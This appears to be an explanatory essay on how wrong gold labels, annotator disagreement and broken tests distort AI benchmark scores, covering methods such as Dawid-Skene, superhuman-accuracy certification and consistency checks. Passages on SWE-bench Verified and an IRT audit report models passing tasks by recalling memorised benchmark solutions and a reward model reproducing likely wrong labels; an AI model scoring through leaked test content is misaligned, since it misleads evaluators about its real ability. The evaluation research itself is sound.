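Suppose that every question in a test has one correct answer, but 5% of the gold labels are wrong. A solver who is always right matches all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones, and so scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must be reproducing some of the errors. If it is right on a share a of the correctly labelled questions and matches a share b of the wrong labels, its score is

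0.95a + 0.05b

Even if the model makes no mistakes on the correctly labelled questions, it has to match 40% of the wrong labels to reach 97%. If it gets 98% of the correctly labelled questions right, it has to match 78% of the wrong labels. With a score of 97%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 98%.

The argument depends on knowing what share of the test's labels are wrong. If auditors found wrong labels in 5% of a random sample of 300 questions, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. The full test might then have only 3% wrong labels, and a model that scores 97% might have answered every question correctly.

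The best achievable accuracy can be higher than the perfect solver's score. Suppose that panels of five set the gold labels for the test on which 10% of the questions touch on a common misconception. Someone who knows all the true answers scores 86.4%. A predictor that always gives the population's majority answer scores 93.2%, although it gets every misconception question wrong and so has a true accuracy of only 90%. A model can therefore gain almost seven points on such a test by giving the common wrong answers.

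Language models learn from text written by people who often share the annotators' misconceptions. A model can therefore match a wrong label without having seen the benchmark or any other labels from the same annotators.

A model trained on labels from the same source as the test labels can learn the annotators' typical errors. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite earlier work in which a program got an inflated score because it overused the same label as the annotators. Random labelling errors, by contrast, usually lowered a program's score.

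Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image-recognition networks on 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which crowdworkers had agreed on a new label. The large network NASNet matched the original, wrong labels most often, at 19.6%, compared with 6.5% for the much smaller ResNet-18. Against the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first with 82.4% and NASNet 29th with 66.3%. The method may explain part of this reversal, because a ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, had suggested the corrected labels. On the full test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

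SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, and a solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. In an audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. They found that 59.4% of these had faulty tests or descriptions that made them very hard or impossible to solve. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who worked only from the descriptions could expect to score about 84%.

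GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a specific parameter name that the task description did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The models OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. OpenAI concluded that the models had been trained on parts of the benchmark and stopped reporting scores on it.

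Known wrong labels can help detect such leaks. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty MMLU questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones, which they regard as possible evidence of memorisation. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used statistical patterns in many models' answers to find labels that were probably wrong. One leading reward model matched 78% of these labels, while comparable models matched 38%. A misconception common among people would probably have affected all the models, so a leak or excessive tuning to the benchmark is a more likely explanation.

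### Adjudication and unanimous labels

Adjudication can correct a majority's mistake if at least one person on the panel notices it and can convince the others. It takes much more time than voting, so Krause and colleagues used it for only a small share of their data. Of the pictures they used to develop their network, they adjudicated 3,737 and left over 1.6 million with ordinary grades. Discussing only disputed items saves money but leaves unanimous errors in place. Zhai and colleagues reduced this risk by also looking for questions on which the models' answers differed sharply from the experts'.

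A cheaper method is to keep only the items on which all annotators agree. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate how well this works if people always agree on easy items and label hard ones by coin flip. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, then with 95% confidence, at most 5% of those 660 are agreements by chance. Two annotators would have to agree on at least 967 items for the same guarantee. The calculation covers only chance agreement, not unanimous errors caused by a shared misconception.

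### Weighting annotators by reliability

An ordinary vote counts everyone equally, which wastes information if some annotators are much better than others. Suppose three people answer yes/no questions independently, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so ignoring the two weaker annotators would be better. The best weight for each vote is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the annotator's accuracy. This gives 2.2 for the strongest annotator and 0.4 for each of the others. The strongest annotator then always outvotes the other two, and accuracy rises to 90%.

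The difficulty is to find out who is reliable without knowing the true answers. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates both together:

1. Start with the majority answers as a provisional guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when another is correct, judging by the provisional answers.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item, so that reliable annotators count for more.
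4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

This can work because reliable people agree with others more often. In the example, the strongest annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the two weaker ones agree with each other only 52% of the time. If all three are right more than half the time and make mistakes independently, their accuracies must be 90%, 60% and 60%.

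Shared mistakes can badly mislead the method. Suppose the two weaker annotators have learned the same wrong rule, so they always agree with each other, and each is still right 60% of the time. They now agree with the strongest annotator 58% of the time. If we assume independent errors, these agreement rates imply that the two weaker annotators are always right and that the strongest one is right only 58% of the time.

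Researchers in medical imaging use a related method called STAPLE to combine several people's markings of the same image. Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, compared STAPLE with voting across four tasks, including finding landslides in satellite images and blood vessels in medical ones. Voting favoured the most obvious features, which programs also find easily, and so made the programs look better than they were. Scores based on STAPLE were close to the average of the scores against individual annotators, but were less dependable when there were few annotators or their markings differed widely. How the researchers combined the markings strongly affected which program ranked highest.

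### Checkable answers

The most direct remedy is to choose questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's judgement. A computer can multiply two numbers or run a program, and a biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. But someone still has to write the question and the grading procedure. On PHYBench, one of the physics tests that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). This equals the reference answer, √6P/18, but the grading program compared the form of the two expressions and gave the model no credit. Such mistakes accounted for 40 of the 56 PHYBench cases that the physicists examined, and they lower a perfect solver's score just as wrong labels do.

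Automatic tests for computer programs can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, yet the best models pass 80.3% of the 731 tasks. A score above 70% doesn't prove that answers have leaked, because models can pass some broken tasks without them. Engineers who reviewed the tasks judged that the main fault in 9.4% of them was a test that let incomplete solutions pass. Models may also sometimes guess from the surrounding code what an overly strict test requires. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

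## Testing a claim that a model is better than people

When a model scores higher than people on a benchmark with some wrong gold labels, it may give the true answer more often than they do, or it may only be better at matching the labels. Scoring both against the true answers would show which, but for many questions nobody has a list of them. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show that human labels alone can sometimes establish that the model is more accurate. They calculate the highest true accuracy that the average annotator could have and the lowest that the model could have. If the model's lowest is above the annotator's highest, the model is better, provided the assumption behind each calculation holds.

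### An upper bound for people

Two annotators agree on an item whenever both give the true answer, and sometimes also because they make the same mistake. Their agreement rate is therefore at least as high as the chance that both are right. If their true accuracies are A and B, then

agreement ≥ P(both right) ≥ A × B

The second step needs the first assumption: when one annotator is right about an item, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Averaging A × B over all pairs of annotators gives the square of their average accuracy, so

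average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

On the 70/30 benchmark, two people agree 58% of the time, so the average person's true accuracy is at most √0.58, or 76%. If the majority answer is correct on every item, the average person is 70% accurate, which is above the agreement rate but below its square root.

The proof requires the average to include each annotator paired with themselves, at 100% agreement. With only a few annotators, these pairs raise the bound noticeably, so Xu and colleagues also calculate an approximate bound without them. The approximate bound can be slightly too low if annotators differ in skill. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and another 60%, independently, and they never give the same wrong answer. They agree on 54% of items, which gives a bound of 73.5%, below their average accuracy of 75%.

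The assumption is safe if the annotators are random members of one population who answer separately, because any two of them will tend to be right on easy items and wrong on hard ones. It can fail for specialists. If two doctors each know only the diseases that the other doesn't, one is more likely to be wrong when the other is right.

### A lower bound for the model

A model can match a gold label because both are right or because both are wrong in the same way. It can give the true answer along with the gold label or in spite of it. Hence

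score = P(both right) + P(both give the same wrong answer)

true accuracy = P(both right) + P(only the model is right)

The model's score is therefore a lower bound on its true accuracy if, on the items with wrong gold labels, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it matches the wrong label. Xu and colleagues assume that on these items the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular wrong one. They call this assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it.

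In one of their examples, with two possible answers, the first labeller is right on 70% of items. The second is right on 80% of those and on 60% of the rest. If the first supplies the gold labels and the second is the model, the model's score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%, and its true accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 74%.

### The calculation for SNLI

The SNLI test set has 10,000 sentence pairs with five labels each. Two labels for the same pair agree about 77.3% of the time, so the approximate bound on a person's accuracy is √0.773 = 0.879. The stricter bound also compares each annotator with themselves. These comparisons always agree and make up one fifth of the total, so they raise average agreement to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.773 = 0.818, and the bound to 0.904.

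Xu and colleagues took the models' scores from earlier papers. They made the same comparison for two versions of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which annotators judge how positive a sentence is.

| Test | Approximate bound for a person | Stricter bound | Best model listed (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.919 |
| Sentiment, two levels | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment, five levels | 0.660 | 0.790 | 0.591 |

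If both assumptions hold, the best SNLI model, a variant of BERT called SemBERT, was at least 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the average annotator. A 2018 model with a score of 0.899 passed only the approximate bound. The result for five levels of sentiment is inconclusive because, although the model scored below the upper bound on human accuracy, people's true accuracy could be far below that bound too.

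A test with a limited number of items could produce such a gap by luck. Xu and colleagues therefore split the gap into two margins, one for the human bound and one for the model's score. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that an average over N independent items, each scored between 0 and 1, exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most

exp(−2Nt²)

and the same limit applies to falling short by t. The confidence score is one minus the two probabilities. It is 0.9999 for SemBERT but only 0.62 for the best model on two-level sentiment, where the test has just 1,821 sentences. Both figures use the approximate human bound. Against the stricter bound, the same formula gives SemBERT a confidence of only about 0.7. The formula also deals only with luck in the choice of items, so a confidence of 0.9999 is no evidence for either assumption.

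### Colours and shapes

To test the assumptions, Xu and colleagues needed questions with known answers. They generated 100 images, each with 20 to 40 coloured objects, and asked ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of three colours was the most common. For another 100 images, ten workers had to find the most common of five shapes. The average worker answered 83.6% of the colour questions correctly but only 54.2% of the shape questions.

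Both assumptions held. When one worker was right about a shape, another was right 58.6% of the time instead of the usual 54.2%. For colours, the figure rose from 83.6% to 85.0%. The researchers also trained two image-recognition models for each task, a strong one on 512 generated images and a weak one on 128. When the workers' vote on a shape was wrong, the strong model gave the true answer 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%. The calculated bounds were on the correct side of the true accuracies. With more than six workers, the method certified the strong model as better than the average person on both tasks.

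This is good evidence that the method works when a model's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors. The models here learned to detect objects in computer-generated images, presumably with correct labels, so they could not have learned the workers' habits of miscounting. SNLI models, however, learn from labels written by much the same workers who labelled the test set, so they could learn those workers' habits.

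### When the model has learned the annotators' errors

Suppose everyone gets the same 80% of the questions on a yes/no test right. The other 20% touch on a common misconception, and each person gets those right only 40% of the time, so the average person is 88% accurate. A model that always gives the most common answer gets all the misconception questions wrong, so its true accuracy is 80%.

People agree on 90.4% of the answers, which gives an approximate human bound of 95.1%. If panels of 25 set the gold labels, they choose the common wrong answer for 84.6% of the misconception questions. The model's score is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.846 = 96.9%, so it would pass the test for being better than the average person, although its true accuracy is eight points lower. With panels of five, the model would score 93.7% and would not pass. More annotators normally tighten the lower bound, but here they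 make the false result more likely.

Some real models satisfy the assumption and others violate it. In the ImageNet audit described earlier, even the network that most often repeated the wrong labels gave the corrected label far more often. The reward model in another audit clearly violates the assumption, because it reproduced most of the probably wrong labels.

Xu and colleagues advise collecting some true answers to check the assumptions. Checking the second assumption takes many true answers, because it concerns only items with wrong gold labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 items will contain only about ten of them. Xu and colleagues also prefer more annotators than possible answers, which rules out the five-level sentiment test with its three annotators, and they warn that colluding annotators could defeat the method.

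The method also requires each item to have a true answer. If two readings of a sentence pair are equally reasonable, a model that is "better than people" at labelling it can only be better at predicting which reading is more popular.

### Better than one person

Even a valid certificate compares the model only with a randomly chosen annotator. In the shape test, the percentages for the images that the workers' vote got wrong are consistent with there being 19 such images out of 100. If so, the vote of ten workers was right on about 81% of the images, while the average worker was right on 54.2%. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would be much better than the average worker but clearly worse than their vote.

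A model can do better than the people it learned from. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which a simple statistical model trained to imitate experts' predictions did better than the experts on new cases. The model probably averaged out the experts' errors, as in the simulations of noisy annotators. But averaging also helps a panel, so a claim that a model is better than a panel needs a separate test. A claim that it is better than experts needs labels from experts, because the average crowdworker may know much less about the subject than a specialist.

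### Fresh judges

One such test is to ask new judges about the items on which the model and the gold label differ. Where the two give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so the difference between their true accuracies comes entirely from the other items:

difference in accuracy = (items only the model gets right − items only the gold label gets right) / all items

Suppose a model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 items, so its answer differs from the gold label on 800. The judges see both answers to each of these items in random order, without knowing which came from the model. They find the model's answer correct for 440 items, the gold label correct for 280, and both wrong for 80. The model is then 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the panel's majority, although the benchmark counts its answers to all 800 items as errors.

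The judges must know more than the original panel, or at least have more time or better evidence. Judges who share the panel's misconception will side with the panel, and on an unfamiliar subject they may accept a wrong answer because it looks plausible, as the crowdworkers did with "scorpion" for a camel spider.

Ding, Botzer and Weninger (*Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, 2021) tried a related method on entity linking, in which a program finds names in a text and links each to the right Wikipedia page. The usual scoring rule requires an exact match with the gold label. If the gold label marks "New York" and the program marks "New York City", the program gets no credit, even if both links would satisfy a reader.

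Ding and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to check the links instead of comparing the links with each other. Each task showed the links from a single source, either one of two programs or the gold labels, and the worker could accept, change or remove each link. The researchers assigned the tasks at random and rejected workers who failed a control task. They paid $6,520 in total for 167,432 judgements on eight data sets.

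The workers accepted nearly all the programs' links, though the same programs had scored poorly under the exact-match rule. They often accepted the programs' links at a higher rate than the gold ones. The gold labels were also incomplete. In the ACE2004 data set, workers accepted 96.4% of the gold links, but nearly 65% of all the links they accepted were missing from the gold labels.

These acceptance rates probably overestimate accuracy. People tend to accept an answer already on the screen, which psychologists call the default effect, and accepting a link took less effort than finding a better one. Both reasons applied to all three sources, so they do not explain why a program did better than the gold labels. But workers could have accepted an adequate link from one source and a better link from another, and the acceptance rates would not show the difference. Judges who see both links side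 by side can say which is better.

### Contradictions between a model's answers

Fresh judges are of little use if no person can tell which answer is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for answers from a model that cannot all be true. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and we know this before the tournament starts.

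In general, such a check needs a rule of the form "if the questions are related in this way, the true answers must be related in that way". The simplest rule is that two wordings of the same question have the same answer. If a model contradicts itself on a share d of such pairs, at least one of the two answers is wrong each time, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

If a model answers two wordings of the same question inconsistently, at least one of the answers is wrong. A model that does this on 10% of such pairs can therefore be at most 95% accurate on them. Calculating this limit requires no human labels except a person's confirmation that the two wordings in each pair mean the same thing.

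Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They took 400,000 positions from real games and swapped the two players' pieces, which should not affect the rating. The rating changed by more than 0.1 in 0.07% of cases. They also rotated or reflected the board in 200,000 generated positions without pawns, and the rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after the move it had recommended.

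Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only three to seven. The researchers also wrote a program that altered positions step by step to make the contradictions worse. It found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling, so a low rate in a random sample does not guarantee a low rate on unusual questions.

They also asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast future events. The table shows how often the forecasts broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives GPT-4's results when the researchers told it to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

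| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new instruction helped with the first rule but not with the others. So a developer who trains a model to pass one consistency test can't assume its answers have become more consistent in general. These models are from 2023, and their failure rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

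In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Hardly anyone would defend both decisions, even though lawyers may disagree about whether a particular suspect should get bail.

Contradictions prove that a model makes mistakes, but they don't prove that people make fewer. Leela contradicts itself and still beats every human player, and the annotators of online comments described earlier often changed their answers when they saw a comment again. Consistency proves even less, because a model can be consistent and wrong. A model that labels every SNLI pair "neutral" never contradicts itself, and one that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every wording. Fluri and colleagues likewise warn against trusting a model merely because it has passed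 consistency checks.

### Humanity's First Exam

A benchmark with known true answers can test consistency and correctness together. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 simple questions, many of them about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations.

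Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, scored 18 models in three ways. The first is accuracy on a single attempt. The second gives a model credit for a family of four questions if it solves them at least once in four attempts. The third gives credit only if the model answers all four correctly on every attempt, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
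| Single attempts | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved with retries | 100% |
| Families solved every time | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the second and third measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

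The average of 85.8% also shows that the leading models' mistakes cluster in certain families. If a model got each answer right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models failed about one family in seven, and roughly a fifth of their answers within those families were wrong. A user whose work involves such questions would find the model far less reliable than an accuracy of 97% suggests.

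*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Errors about position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped models much less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

The results don't show how often models fail at simple questions in general. When writing the original questions, Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. This excluded the many easy questions that all five models always answered correctly.

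Comparing 85.8% with an assumed human score of 100% would also be a mistake. A person who carelessly gets one answer in a hundred wrong would give 16 correct answers in a row only 85% of the time. To find out whether people are more reliable than the models, researchers would have to score people under the same rule, with all four variations and all four attempts.

### When a test stops separating models

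Stricter scoring can also help when the leading models' scores on a benchmark become too similar to rank. Akhtar and colleagues, whose definition of a saturated benchmark does not depend on human scores, measure this similarity with an index. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

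saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. The index was high for 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the effect of age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items tended to have a lower index. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had secret questions.

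The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replace the number of items with its square root, so a test of 10,000 items counts as 100. If the best model on such a test scores 91.9% and the fifth best 90.9%, the index is 0.94. With the actual number of items, it would be 0.002, and the benchmark would count as separating the models very well. When they repeated their analysis with the actual numbers, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

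A high index also does not show why the scores are so close. The models may all have mastered the task, or have reached a limit set by disagreement or wrong labels, or share a weakness that a future model will overcome. Akhtar and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases because they use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. An independent estimate of the best achievable accuracy could distinguish them. If that estimate is 90% and five models score about 89%, the benchmark can measure little further improvement. If they all score about 75%, the benchmark may be useful again when a better model appears.

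A different scoring rule can sometimes separate the models again. On Humanity's First Exam, the single-attempt scores of the top five models lie within two points of each other, so the index is about 0.85. Their scores for solving whole families every time span 12 points. Although there are only a quarter as many families as questions, the index falls to about 0.48, which Akhtar and colleagues would call moderate.
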